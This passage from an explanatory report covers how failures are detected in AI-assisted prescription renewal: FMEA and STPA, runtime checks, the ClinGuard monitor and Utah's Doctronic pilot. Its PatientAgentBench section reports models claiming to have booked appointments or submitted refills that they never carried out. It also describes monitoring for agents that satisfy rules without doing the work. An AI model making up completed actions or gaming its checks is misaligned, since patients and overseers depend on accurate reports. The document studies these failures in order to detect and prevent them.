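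The EU has settled that last question in its revised Product Liability Directive, which counts software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. The patient must still show that the software was defective, although a court may presume this in some technically complex cases.

Legal liability can stay with a person even as machines take over more of the work. Elish cites an American aviation rule, unchanged for decades, that makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Courts have consistently upheld it, although the autopilot now controls most of a typical flight. If courts treated prescribing the same way, a doctor would remain liable for renewals that the AI had in effect decided. A hospital's contract with the developer can determine which of them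 pays for a claim, but it doesn't normally take away the patient's right to sue.

Responsibility for a prescription renewal depends largely on what the doctor saw when she approved it. Three years later, the practice may still have the prescription but no copy of the AI's summary, and an updated AI might write a different one from the same record. The practice should therefore store the summary with each approval, along with the list of documents the AI used, the software version and the time the doctor spent. A court could then tell whether she ignored a warning or never received one. If she had only 40 seconds for the review, the court could also ask who was responsible for that limit.

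## Specifying how failures will be detected

In the responsibility table, the prescribing lead monitors the AI's performance at most steps. If her written duty is only to "monitor for errors", she has to decide which records to open, how many mistakes are too many and what to do about them. She might reasonably read the complaints once a month, which would miss an error affecting a patient on ramipril who feels well.

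A usable entry covers eight things:

- the *failure mode*, a specific way in which a step can go wrong
- a sign of it that someone can observe
- the threshold at which the sign calls for action
- the person or software that detects it
- the longest acceptable time to detection
- the response
- the owner, who keeps the entry working
- the *fallback*, meaning what the workflow does while the AI step is stopped or unavailable

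The sign used to detect a failure has to be something that the failure would change. England's routine breast-screening figures didn't reveal the missing invitations. The failure also has to be found while there is still time to correct it. If a request for more tablets is wrongly refused when a patient has three days' supply left, and arranging more takes a day, someone has to find the error within two days.

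### Parts that break

*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) is a way of finding possible failures before they happen. Engineers developed it for military equipment in the mid-twentieth century, and hospitals adopted it around 2000. A team that knows the work asks how each step could fail, why, and with what effect. For the renewal, the team might be a doctor, the pharmacist, a receptionist and someone from the software supplier.

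They then score each failure mode, usually from 1 to 10, on *severity* (how much harm it does), *occurrence* (how often it happens) and *detectability* (how hard it is to notice in time, so a high score is bad). The team multiplies the three scores to get the risk priority number and starts with the failure mode that has the highest number. The scores below are invented.

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Product |
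|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software can't read a scanned letter, and the summary leaves it out | 9 | 3 | 9 | 243 |
| A reminder about a blood test goes to an old phone number | 4 | 6 | 5 | 120 |
| The AI reads "5 mg" as "50 mg" | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |

The unread letter is easy to find with FMEA. Anyone who reviews the retrieval step asks what happens if the software can't read a document, and answering that question reveals the missing potassium result.

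The ranking is less trustworthy because it comes from multiplying scores that only indicate order. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 4, but it isn't two and a half times as bad. In the table, a tenfold overdose that could kill someone comes out half as urgent as a misdirected reminder.

One remedy is to deal first with every failure mode above a certain severity, whatever the product of its three scores. The car industry's 2019 handbook replaces the product with a table that assigns a priority to each combination of scores, with severity counting most. A health-care version from the US Department of Veterans Affairs multiplies only severity and probability, then uses a decision tree to check whether an existing control would catch the failure and whether it would be obvious anyway. A practice with data can replace the ranks with quantities. Severity, occurrence and detectability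 correspond to *L*, *p* and 1 − *q* in the loss formula. Multiplying these quantities is sound because a loss of 1,000 really is ten times a loss of 100.

New frameworks for AI still multiply ranks. In *VITAL*, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) describe how drug companies might validate AI agents. They rate an agent's autonomy from 1 to 10, then multiply by factors for how hard its actions are to reverse, how hard its workings are to inspect and how much it could affect patients. When they tried smaller factors, three of their four example systems dropped into a less demanding category.

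Minimum categories partly protect against this. An agent that acts by itself in direct patient care always falls in the highest one. But this rule would apparently put renewing a moisturising cream in the same category as renewing ramipril, so a practice would still need another way to tell them apart.

### Failures in which nothing breaks

On Monday a hospital doctor stops a patient's ramipril because her kidneys are failing. The hospital sends its letter within the agreed three days. On Tuesday her daughter asks for the usual repeat prescription. The AI finds ramipril on the current medication list, a normal potassium result from last month and no warning signs, so it renews the drug. Every part of the system did what its designers intended, so a team looking for broken parts could easily overlook this case.

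*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and her colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looks for unsafe orders instead of broken parts. It has four stages:

1. The team names the losses it wants to prevent and the dangerous situations that lead to them, such as a patient taking a drug that has become unsafe for her.
2. It draws a diagram of who controls what, and what information comes back to each controller. Here the AI controls the supply of tablets, the duty doctor controls the AI, and the hospital can also change the treatment.
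3. For each order, or *control action*, it asks when that action would be unsafe.
4. It works out how each unsafe action could come about, including through late information or two controllers acting at once.

The third stage uses four standard prompts.

| How a control action can be unsafe | Example: renewing ramipril |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when the patient needs it | A patient with heart failure runs out of tablets |
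| Someone gives it when it is dangerous | The latest potassium result is 6.5 |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The renewal goes out an hour before the blood result arrives |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | Renewals continue for years after the treatment should have had a review |

The diagram from the second stage already shows that two controllers can change the same treatment, and that news of a change by the hospital takes three days to reach the AI. The team could have the AI ask every patient whether anyone has changed their medicines, or have it send requests to a doctor for two weeks after a hospital stay.

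STPA can also identify the unread letter, as one of many reasons the AI's information might be wrong. But it takes longer than FMEA and doesn't rank the problems identified. A small practice could sensibly use FMEA for the whole workflow and save STPA for the two or three actions that could kill someone.

### What the standards require

ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, requires a manufacturer to identify hazards, estimate and control the risks, judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep collecting information once the device is in use. England has two further standards for health software, both of which require a risk assessment, according to NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*. DCB0129 applies to developers, who must also run a proportionate risk-management process, keep safety documents and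 appoint a clinical safety officer, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. DCB0160 requires the hospital or practice to assess and manage the risks of using the software in its own setting. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* asks suppliers for a risk-management plan, a hazard log and a safety case report under DCB0129. A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place.

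The current English versions of the standards date from 2018. In 2025, focus groups of manufacturers, care providers and safety officers told NHS England that the standards lacked rules on governing AI and needed stronger rules on monitoring systems after they go live. A consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*. For now, a practice can meet them even if its hazard log entry for a wrong renewal reads "clinician to monitor".

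### Five failures written out

The table below gives full entries for five failures at the imaginary practice. The numbers are illustrative. The last column relies on inserting one test error a day into the doctor's queue.

| | Wrong renewal | Wrong refusal | Missing records treated as normal | Action reported but never carried out | Reviewer approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Failure mode** | Ramipril goes out although the latest potassium result is 6.0 or higher | The practice refuses an epilepsy drug that the patient still needs | The summary leaves out a hospital letter without saying so | The AI logs an order as sent, but the pharmacy never gets it | The duty doctor clicks "approve" without judging the case |
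| **Observable sign** | A ramipril order and a high result on the same record | A refusal, no new supply and few tablets left | A document in the record that isn't on the summary's list | No receipt from the pharmacy's system | She approves test errors |
| **Threshold** | One order | One patient with three days' supply left | One document | One order with no receipt after 15 minutes | Five test errors missed in a row |
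| **Detector** | A fixed rule that reads the laboratory's results directly | Software makes a list each morning, and the pharmacist reads it | Software compares the two lists of documents | A timer outside the AI | The software that inserts the test errors |
| **Longest time to detection** | Before transmission, or overnight if the result arrives later | One day | Before the screening questions | 30 minutes | One working week |
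| **Response** | Block the order, or phone the patient if it has gone | The duty doctor reconsiders and arranges a short supply where safe | Send the case and the document to the duty doctor | Check for a duplicate, resend the order and tell the patient | Talk to her, cut her caseload and recheck the week's high-risk approvals |
| **Owner** | Prescribing lead | Pharmacist | Prescribing lead | Manager | Prescribing lead |
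| **Fallback** | A doctor decides every ramipril renewal from the full record | The AI may only renew or escalate | A doctor opens the full record for any medicine that needs blood tests | Staff send orders from the ordinary prescribing screen | A second doctor reviews high-risk medicines |

Each entry covers less than its heading suggests. The potassium rule does not cover other drugs, so every high-risk medicine needs its own rule. Comparing documents reveals a letter that the AI skipped, but not one that it listed and misread, or one that the hospital never sent. A refusal on the refusal list may have been sound, and the list only ensures that someone checks it before the patient's tablets run out.

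The threshold of five missed test errors in a row is a compromise between avoiding false alarms and detecting failures quickly. A good doctor who catches 70% of test errors will still miss three in a row about once every 50 tests, or every ten working weeks. People would soon stop taking an alarm seriously if it went off that often for good doctors. The same doctor would miss five in a row only about once in 590 tests, or more than two years. A doctor who approves everything reaches five within a week, and one whose catch rate has slipped to 40% takes about six weeks on average.

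By the end of that week, the doctor who approves everything has also approved about 200 real renewals, so the response includes rechecking the dangerous ones. Her approval rate alone wouldn't have revealed the problem, because a careful doctor also approves nearly everything from an accurate AI. If the prescribing lead is also the duty doctor that week, someone else has to be responsible for this entry.

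### Actions that never happened

Some language models report sending an order that they never sent, which ordinary software seldom does. Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *PatientAgentBench*, had ten models act as a primary-care assistant for the same 1,200 invented patients, played by another language model. The assistant could use 15 software tools, for example to request a refill or book an appointment. The test system logged every tool use, so what the assistant told the patient could be compared with what it had done.

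Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model from Alibaba, frequently reported that it had booked appointments or submitted refills when it had not used any tool. It tended either to carry out a task correctly or to make up the result. Only 58% of its conversations met the minimum standard for handling the workflow, compared with 97% or 98% for the four leading models, from Anthropic and OpenAI. Those four never claimed to have finished a task without using the corresponding tool, but some Claude models repeatedly told patients that an appointment was on 2 July when the tool had booked it for 3 July.

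A practice has to test whether a model claims actions it hasn't taken, because the model's general ability isn't a reliable guide. GPT-OSS-120B, a weak model, scored only slightly better overall than Alibaba's larger Qwen3-235B, but it rarely made such false claims and usually offered the patient a workaround.

The scores need some caution because the two language models that graded the conversations, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also came first and second in the ranking. Eight clinicians checked 75 of the conversations, and their average scores were within one point of the models' on a five-point scale in 79% to 93% of cases, depending on the quality being rated. The models graded safety more strictly than the clinicians did. The study doesn't give a separate rate for made-up actions, and real patients may behave differently from simulated ones. But the assistant's tool use is recorded,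 so this finding depends less on the graders' judgement than most.

The agents also often processed a request such as "refill my medication" without asking any clinical questions, even when the patient took several drugs. The four leading models met the minimum standard for assessing how urgently a patient needed care in 76% to 88% of their conversations, and the weakest models met it in 32%. A renewal processed without clinical questions can pass every technical check, because the AI used the right tool with the right details. A practice could detect these renewals by having software list the ones that went out with no screening answers on file.

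### Checks while the system runs

The earliest way to catch a problem is an *input check*, which tests whether the data are complete and make sense before the AI sees the case. If the laboratory normally sends 60 results a day and has sent none today, the practice should hold renewals that depend on blood tests. The check should also look for contradictory data. About 2% of the invented patients in PatientAgentBench had impossible records, such as a pregnancy in a male patient, and the weaker agents tended to proceed as if the records were valid. GPT-OSS-120B's average safety score was 3.35 out of 5 on ordinary cases and 2.67 on cases with impossible records.

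Fixed rules can check a decision after the AI has made it. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, describe two errors that a simple rule could catch. In one, a woman with rheumatoid arthritis asked for a methotrexate refill, and her pill bottle said 10 mg daily. Claude Opus 4.7 recommended the refill as written, although people with this disease normally take methotrexate once a week and taking it every day can be fatal. In the other, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended another year of a contraceptive pill containing oestrogen for a woman who had had an unexplained blood clot in her leg, although the clot was in the notes it had received.

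The models had been instructed to name any missing information that mattered. A rule that blocks daily methotrexate doesn't depend on the model following such an instruction, but the patient information a rule uses has to come from a source other than the AI. If the rule about clots uses the AI's summary and the summary leaves out the clot, the rule will approve the pill. The rule should check the diagnosis codes in the record instead, though it will still miss a clot that appears only in a scanned letter.

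*Random audits*, in which a person checks unflagged cases, can find faults that no rule covers. If a new fault affects one renewal in ten, a pharmacist who audits 30 at random has a 96% chance of seeing at least one case. If it affects one in 200, her chance is only 14%. Audits therefore find common faults quickly but often miss rare ones, even when those are dangerous.

*Drift measures* detect changes in the overall pattern. Suppose a practice gets 100 requests a day and the AI normally escalates 20. Then the laboratory changes its report format, the AI stops recognising some abnormal results, and escalations fall to 15. The doctors have less to do, so nobody complains.

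A *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, can reveal such a change. Each day the software subtracts the number of escalations from 18 (the usual 20 minus a small allowance) and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. At 15 escalations a day, the total grows by 3 daily and passes an alarm level of 16 on the sixth day. A single day with only 10 escalations adds 8, which four normal days cancel out. Ordinary random variation would set off this alarm less than once a year.

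The alarm is a signal for the prescribing lead to audit more cases. It doesn't prove that the AI has become worse, since the patients may have been healthier that week. The practice also needs a new baseline after each software update. If the update introduced a fault, the new baseline will include its effects, so someone should audit a sample before accepting it.

### Outcomes that arrive late

Patient outcomes are the most convincing evidence, but they emerge slowly and are hard to interpret. Suppose a group of practices normally sees five hospital admissions a year for high potassium among its patients on ramipril. If the AI doubled the risk, an alarm set at ten admissions would fail to go off in nearly half of all years. The group could pool its figures with others, but it would still detect the problem only after patients had been harmed.

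Epic, a large American supplier of patient-record software, makes a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals used it and had many cases to learn from, but many did not check it on their own patients. In an external validation published in 2021, covering about 38,000 hospital stays, University of Michigan researchers found that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts on 18% of all patients.

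The sepsis model's AUC was 0.63. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Results elsewhere ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* found the same pattern across several of Epic's models, which did worse and varied more in independent studies than in the company's own figures.

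Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version, unlike the first, learns from each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. These are much better than the first version's, but accuracy still differed considerably between institutions and most alerts were false. The study advises every hospital to validate the model locally.

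A hospital could have found the first version's weakness without waiting for a published study. It had records of its sepsis treatments and the software's alerts, so it could have counted how many treated patients had triggered an alert before treatment began. An alert that comes after the doctor has ordered antibiotics looks like a success in the data but comes too late to help. A specification would have included this count, the minimum acceptable share of patients with an early alert, and the person responsible for calculating it each quarter.

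### Returning cases to people automatically

Once a check detects a failure, someone has to stop the AI, and that person may be asleep or with a patient. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that stops the AI automatically. The software sits between an AI agent and the hospital's systems and compares each action the agent proposes with written policies and a fixed snapshot of the patient's data. It then approves the action, returns it for revision, or blocks it and alerts a person.

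The agent has three levels of autonomy for each kind of task. At level 0 it drafts actions that nobody carries out, at level 1 a person approves each action, and at level 2 it acts alone on defined, low-risk administrative tasks. Near-misses, delays, worse results for one group of patients or a missing acknowledgement can all lower the level. The design aims to lower it within seconds when a single case goes wrong, and uses a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart to detect slower trends. It also raises an alarm if ClinGuard has approved everything the agent proposes and the policies haven't changed recently. Someone then has to check whether the agent has learned to satisfy the rules without doing the work.

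Wu and colleagues tested ClinGuard's checks by planting faults in proposals based on synthetic records or stored hospital records. The faults included an invented policy number, out-of-date patient data and a half-finished task reported as complete. ClinGuard caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in the synthetic set and 87.4% of 500 in the hospital set. In the synthetic set, it caught at least 99% of every type except missing prerequisites. It caught 56.5% of those, mainly because the documents were already missing from the unaltered cases. The checks added about a tenth of a second to a process that took around 25 seconds.

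No proposal in the test was approved, partly because the records lacked required forms, so the test can't show how well ClinGuard lets good work through. The faults also came from the system's own list of rules, so they were the kind it should catch. The automatic downgrade has never run in live care. A trial planned at Duke University's hospitals is about finding nursing-home places for patients, and prescription refills are only listed as a possible later use. Three of the framework's developers have applied for a patent on it.

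An automatic downgrade also needs people to take over. If the AI has been deciding 80 of the practice's 100 daily requests, returning them all to the duty doctor gives her five times as many cases in the middle of a working day. She may then start approving requests by reflex. The fallback plan could have her start with the patients who have the fewest tablets left and leave requests for moisturising creams until the next day. ClinGuard needs a similar plan for its own breakdowns, because it blocks every action when it can't write to its log.

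### Testing the reviewer as a control

Returning cases to a doctor is a safeguard only if the doctor catches the errors. In VITAL, Burugupalli and colleagues treat human review as a control that a company must specify and test like any other. They rate a system's risk before counting any benefit from review, so adding an approval button can't make a dangerous system look safe.

They consider oversight effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm, which closely matches Sterz and colleagues' conditions. They also consider when the review takes place, since a reviewer at the end may not see an earlier omission, and one near the beginning can't control what the system does afterwards.

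This suggests testing the renewal by planting faults earlier in the workflow as well as in the finished prescription. A tester could remove a hospital letter from the summary and see whether the duty doctor notices on her usual screen in her usual three minutes. If she never does, her review doesn't catch this failure, and the practice has to rely on comparing the documents. The tester should also press the stop button during a busy session to check that it works.

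VITAL hasn't yet been tested this way. Its developers, most of them at AstraZeneca, NVIDIA and the research company IQVIA, drew on 113 sources and interviews with 18 experts. They then applied the framework to four uses in drug development, two of them real systems at AstraZeneca and two illustrative. None involved treating patients. The developers plan to study three to five systems over 12 to 18 months to see whether independent assessors reach the same risk category and how many known failures the validation detects.

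### Reviewing individual failures

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences to learn from bad outcomes without blaming anyone. Mui and colleagues propose the same for AI failures and near-misses. The clinician who notices the problem records the tool, its input and output, what a safe output would have been, and the actual or potential harm. Investigators then add technical details such as the software version and the logs. If these are unavailable, reviewers go ahead without them and treat the gap as a weakness to fix.

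The reviewers classify each case in four parts. For the methotrexate refill, the *trigger* was an incomplete medication history and a bottle labelled "daily". The *mechanism* was that the AI followed the label and missed a well-known danger. The *clinical pathway* was a harmful recommendation that a doctor might have accepted. The *corrective action* included a fixed check of how often the patient takes the drug and a pharmacist's review of high-risk refills. Each action gets an owner and a deadline, so it can be added directly to the practice's failure table.

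The evidence for this method is thin. Mui and colleagues tested it on five cases they produced by giving language models written scenarios, so no patients were involved. Two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications, but their initials match those of two of the paper's authors, who would be expected to apply their own categories consistently. Nobody has shown that hospitals using the method have fewer repeat failures. The method also depends on someone reporting the problem. If a pharmacist corrects a daily methotrexate order without telling anyone, that patient is protected, but the AI will make the same recommendation for the next one.

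## Removing human review in stages: prescription renewal in Utah

Once a practice can detect failures, it can withdraw human review gradually and bring it back if the AI does badly. Utah is trying this with prescription renewals. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew some medicines for $4 through Doctronic, an AI service, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Under the plan, physicians check every renewal at first and later only a sample.

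### Four stages of release

A request for ramipril could pass through four arrangements as the practice learns more about its AI.

| Stage | What happens to the request | AI errors that reach the patient | What the practice learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | A doctor decides without seeing the AI's answer, which the software only records | None | How often the AI differs from an unaided doctor |
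| Review before release | A doctor sees the AI's answer and approves or changes it | Those the doctor misses | How often doctors change the AI's decisions |
| Review after release | The renewal goes to the pharmacy, and a doctor checks it later | All, though the doctor may correct some in time | Whether reviewers find errors before they do harm |
| Audits | The AI decides alone, and a doctor checks a sample | All, and nobody looks at most of them | Whether the AI is getting worse |

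A silent trial gives the fairest comparison because the AI's answer can't influence the doctor. The English study that ran Google's mammography AI on new cases without affecting anyone's care was a silent trial. A silent trial can't show how doctors behave once they see the AI's answers, so a practice still needs the next stage.

Review after release protects a patient only if the doctor reads the case, and acts on it, within the recovery window.

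The practice should decide in advance which results would let the AI move to the next stage and which would send it back one. Otherwise the AI will probably move forward on a certain date or after a certain number of cases, however well or badly it did.

### What a run of error-free cases proves

Suppose doctors check the AI's first 250 renewals and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of 250 correct renewals in a row is (1 − *p*)^250. At an error rate of 1.2%, that chance is about 5%, so 1.2% is the upper 95% bound on the error rate. For any large number *n* of error-free cases, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

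| Error-free cases | Upper 95% bound on the error rate | Chance of seeing no case of a harm that strikes once in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

A single error among the 250 raises the bound to about 1.9%.

In the earlier example of the loss rule, a one-minute review was worthwhile only if the error rate was above about 1.2%. So 250 flawless cases would be just enough to stop reviewing that step, if the doctors could recognise every error and future patients resembled the ones they had checked. But 250 cases would be far too few to rule out a rare and serious harm. A harm that occurs once in 1,000 renewals has a 78% chance of not appearing in 250 cases, but it would occur about ten times a year in a service that handles 10,000 renewals a year.

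### What Utah allows

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets the terms of the pilot. Although it is titled a draft, the AI office, the state's licensing division and the company signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025. It was to last 12 months and could be extended once, by up to 12 more. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as open in mid-November 2026, which suggests that the state extended the agreement.

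Under the agreement, the licensing division doesn't enforce its rules against unlicensed practice when the AI renews a prescription. It also doesn't discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, if the clinician has no direct contact with the patient. A prescription can therefore carry the name of a clinician who never judged the case.

The AI may renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. It may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances. The permitted list has 192 entries, including vitamin D, antihistamines, antidepressants, ramipril, drugs that prevent clots and a drug for irregular heartbeat.

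A request goes through these steps:

1. The patient creates an account and proves their identity through an outside company.
2. The patient photographs the medicine's label or bottle, and the software matches the name and reads the dose.
3. The software looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.
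4. The AI asks why the patient takes the drug, how well it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms and recent illness. It also asks about any blood tests that were due.
5. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the renewal goes to the pharmacy. Otherwise a physician decides.

If the software can't read the label, the patient gets an email address for technical support instead of a physician. Someone with a smudged label and three tablets left could run out while waiting for a reply.

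The AI must also escalate a case automatically if the information conflicts, the patient's condition suggests a complication, or the case exceeds a preset complexity threshold. The agreement doesn't say what that threshold is. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians. This is a useful check by someone outside the company, but a pharmacist often can't see the patient's blood tests either.

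Doctronic must send the state a monthly report with the number of renewals its AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed with each type of decision, complaints, and a random sample of cases. It must also report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". Either side may end the agreement at any time for any reason. If the company fails to meet its obligations and can't produce an adequate plan to fix the problem, the agreement lapses and the state can enforce the usual rules again. But no set number of errors or injuries forces the AI to stop or return to an earlier phase.

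### The three phases

The agreement has no silent trial. It starts with review before release, on real patients.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Share the AI approves, agreement with physicians, successful transmission |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
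| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

In phase three, the company must also analyse escalated cases every quarter and clinical outcomes every year.

The signed text counts patients across the whole system, but other accounts count separately for each drug class. According to JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class before the AI may approve later ones in that class. Nonalgorithmic also applies the numbers to each group of medicines, and adds the 1,000 later reviews. The list sorts its drugs into nine classes, so 250 for each would make 2,250. The AI office's director can amend the plan in writing, so these accounts may reflect a later change.

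Under the signed text, 250 patients would be spread over 192 drugs, an average of 1.3 per drug. Common drugs would account for most of the patients, and many other drugs would reach phase two with no reviewed cases. Lowering the upper bound on the error rate to 1% for each drug would take about 300 error-free cases per drug, or 57,600 in all. Requiring that many would be impractical and unnecessary for a drug like vitamin D, but the state could do so for the few drugs that can kill someone.

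None of the measures has a pass mark. Several, such as speed and the share of requests the AI approves, reflect convenience and could improve while safety got worse. Phase two also has no deadline for the physician's review, although the patient may start taking the medicine the same day.

Phase three would reliably find only common faults. Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September 2026, or about 257 a month. Even if every request led to a renewal, a 5–10% sample would contain 13 to 26 cases a month. If a new fault affected one renewal in 100, a month's sample would have a 12–23% chance of including an affected case.

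Utah has since set pass marks for another company, Legion Health, which renews some psychiatric medicines with AI. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review before release, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000. Pass marks are a clear improvement because the AI can fail to meet them. Still, the AI would pass with four disagreements in the first 250, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 3.6%.

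### Why agreement isn't accuracy

Suppose 1,000 patients renew ramipril, and ten of them have a dangerous potassium result in a hospital record that neither the AI nor the reviewing physician can open. The AI renews all ten and the physician approves them, so the two agree in 100% of cases even though both are wrong in 1%.

The researchers Jaiswal, Gorijavolu, Hernandez-Boussard and Celi criticized the pilot in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026. Nonalgorithmic reports that they found nothing in the public documents to show that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. They wrote that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

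Physicians can also agree with the AI too often because they read its decision first and anchor on it. Utah's agreement with Doctronic doesn't require them to record their own decision before they see the AI's. They also work for Doctronic, which wants to move to the next phase. Some disagreements will be the physician's mistake, though, so a lower agreement rate doesn't necessarily mean a worse AI.

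The company's own evidence has similar limits. Its proposal to the state cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. When the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers preferred the AI's in 36.1% of those cases. Doctronic's chief executive and a co-founder helped write the study. Its patients had new complaints, so it provides little evidence about renewals.

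Measuring accuracy requires information the AI didn't have. For a random sample of renewals, the state could obtain each patient's full record, ask a physician outside the company to decide the case without seeing the AI's answer, and phone the patient a few weeks later.

### Results up to October 2026

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published the state's first assessment about three months after the launch, on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It had received two monthly reports, and neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the cases in which its physicians disagreed with the AI from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thought the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office also said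 it had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

State figures from May 2026 show that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and the physicians judged 69% of these escalations appropriate. This works out to about 85% agreement overall. The 91% would be well below the threshold that Legion has to meet. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) notes that the figures come from a limited number of cases and from physicians taking part in the programme.

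On 22 October, the Utah radio station KUER published later figures that Doctronic had reported to the state and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 refill requests made from January to September. Reviewers flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns, and both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI on each one. The company publicly claims 97% agreement with physicians and no adverse events. The state was only then starting to check the company's figures, with ten volunteer clinicians instead of an official auditor.

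Fewer than 600 out of 2,317 is at most 26%, far below the 72% that the AI had recommended for renewal in May. The two percentages may count different things. For example, the 2,317 may include people who gave up or failed the identity check.

The 13 flags are stronger evidence of error than one physician's objections would be, because two physicians independently objected to each renewal. Calculating an error rate requires knowing how many renewals the physicians reviewed. If they reviewed 600, the rate would be 2.2%, with a plausible range of about 1.2% to 3.7%. Under the loss rule, that is higher than a practice should accept for ramipril, though perhaps acceptable for an antihistamine.

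The absence of reported adverse events is weak evidence of safety. Doctronic has to report only the harm it hears about, and a patient who goes to hospital with a dangerous heart rhythm may never connect it with a refill or tell the company.

It isn't clear whether the pilot has left phase one. The state said it was still there in April and early May. Origo reported in October that a physician had to approve every renewal before release, but it relied on the May figures, so its description of the phase could be equally old. The phrase "completed by the AI" doesn't resolve this, because it could include renewals that a physician approved before release. If physicians still approve every renewal, the state has kept that review in place well beyond the 250 patients in the agreement.

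### The dispute over patients' records

On 6 May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) on whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's medical record. The memorandum acknowledges that the AI lacks some patient information. Surescripts shows which medicines a pharmacy has dispensed, but a full record may also contain kidney function, potassium, blood pressure, new diagnoses and hospital letters. For example, a hospital doctor may have stopped ramipril last week while the pharmacy data still show an active prescription.

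The office argues that ordinary renewals often depend on little information too. A doctor covering for a colleague may work through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests. Telehealth companies have renewed medicines for years without patients' earlier records. In most states, pharmacists can give an emergency refill when they can't reach the prescriber. In Utah, the refill can be a 30-day supply or the quantity last dispensed.

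This comparison is fair up to a point. A practice whose doctors approve renewals by reflex can't claim to be much safer than an AI. But the memorandum acknowledges that there is little national data on how carefully doctors review each renewal. It also acknowledges that an emergency doctor can examine the patient, that a local pharmacist may know the patient, and that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is where Doctronic works. The pharmacist's refill is a stopgap, while a Doctronic renewal may supply 90 days of medication and replace an appointment.

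The office considered three options:

- **Option A:** the AI may renew a medicine only if it can retrieve the patient's record, or if the patient accepts a free video appointment with a clinician, who then starts a record.
- **Option B:** Doctronic must recommend one or the other, but patients may decline both and still get a renewal. The company records their reasons.
- **Option C:** nothing changes.

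It recommended option B because option A would make renewals only slightly safer, option B would leave the AI with about as much information as many ordinary prescribers have, and the pilot would produce valuable data. The office also warned that option A would limit access for people who have no regular doctor or whose doctor's records are hard to retrieve. By one estimate, 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, but this overstates the problem because those patients could still take the free appointment. The stronger objection to the appointment is that a clinician who sees a patient by video doesn't automatically get last month's potassium result either.

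Option B would produce useful data on why people decline, but it would not help a patient who declines because they feel well, as the man with high potassium would.

### Drugs that need blood tests

The office thought that compulsory records would add little safety because the list leaves out the drugs for which they would matter most. The memorandum states that the list excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring, but a few pages later it proposes requiring laboratory results for several drugs on the list.

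| Drugs | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and similar drugs for irregular heartbeat | Remove them from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Ask about bleeding, signs of stroke, interacting drugs and planned procedures before each refill, and escalate any "yes"; a first supply of 30 days; a physician visit at about day 90 and a review twice a year; current laboratory results on file |
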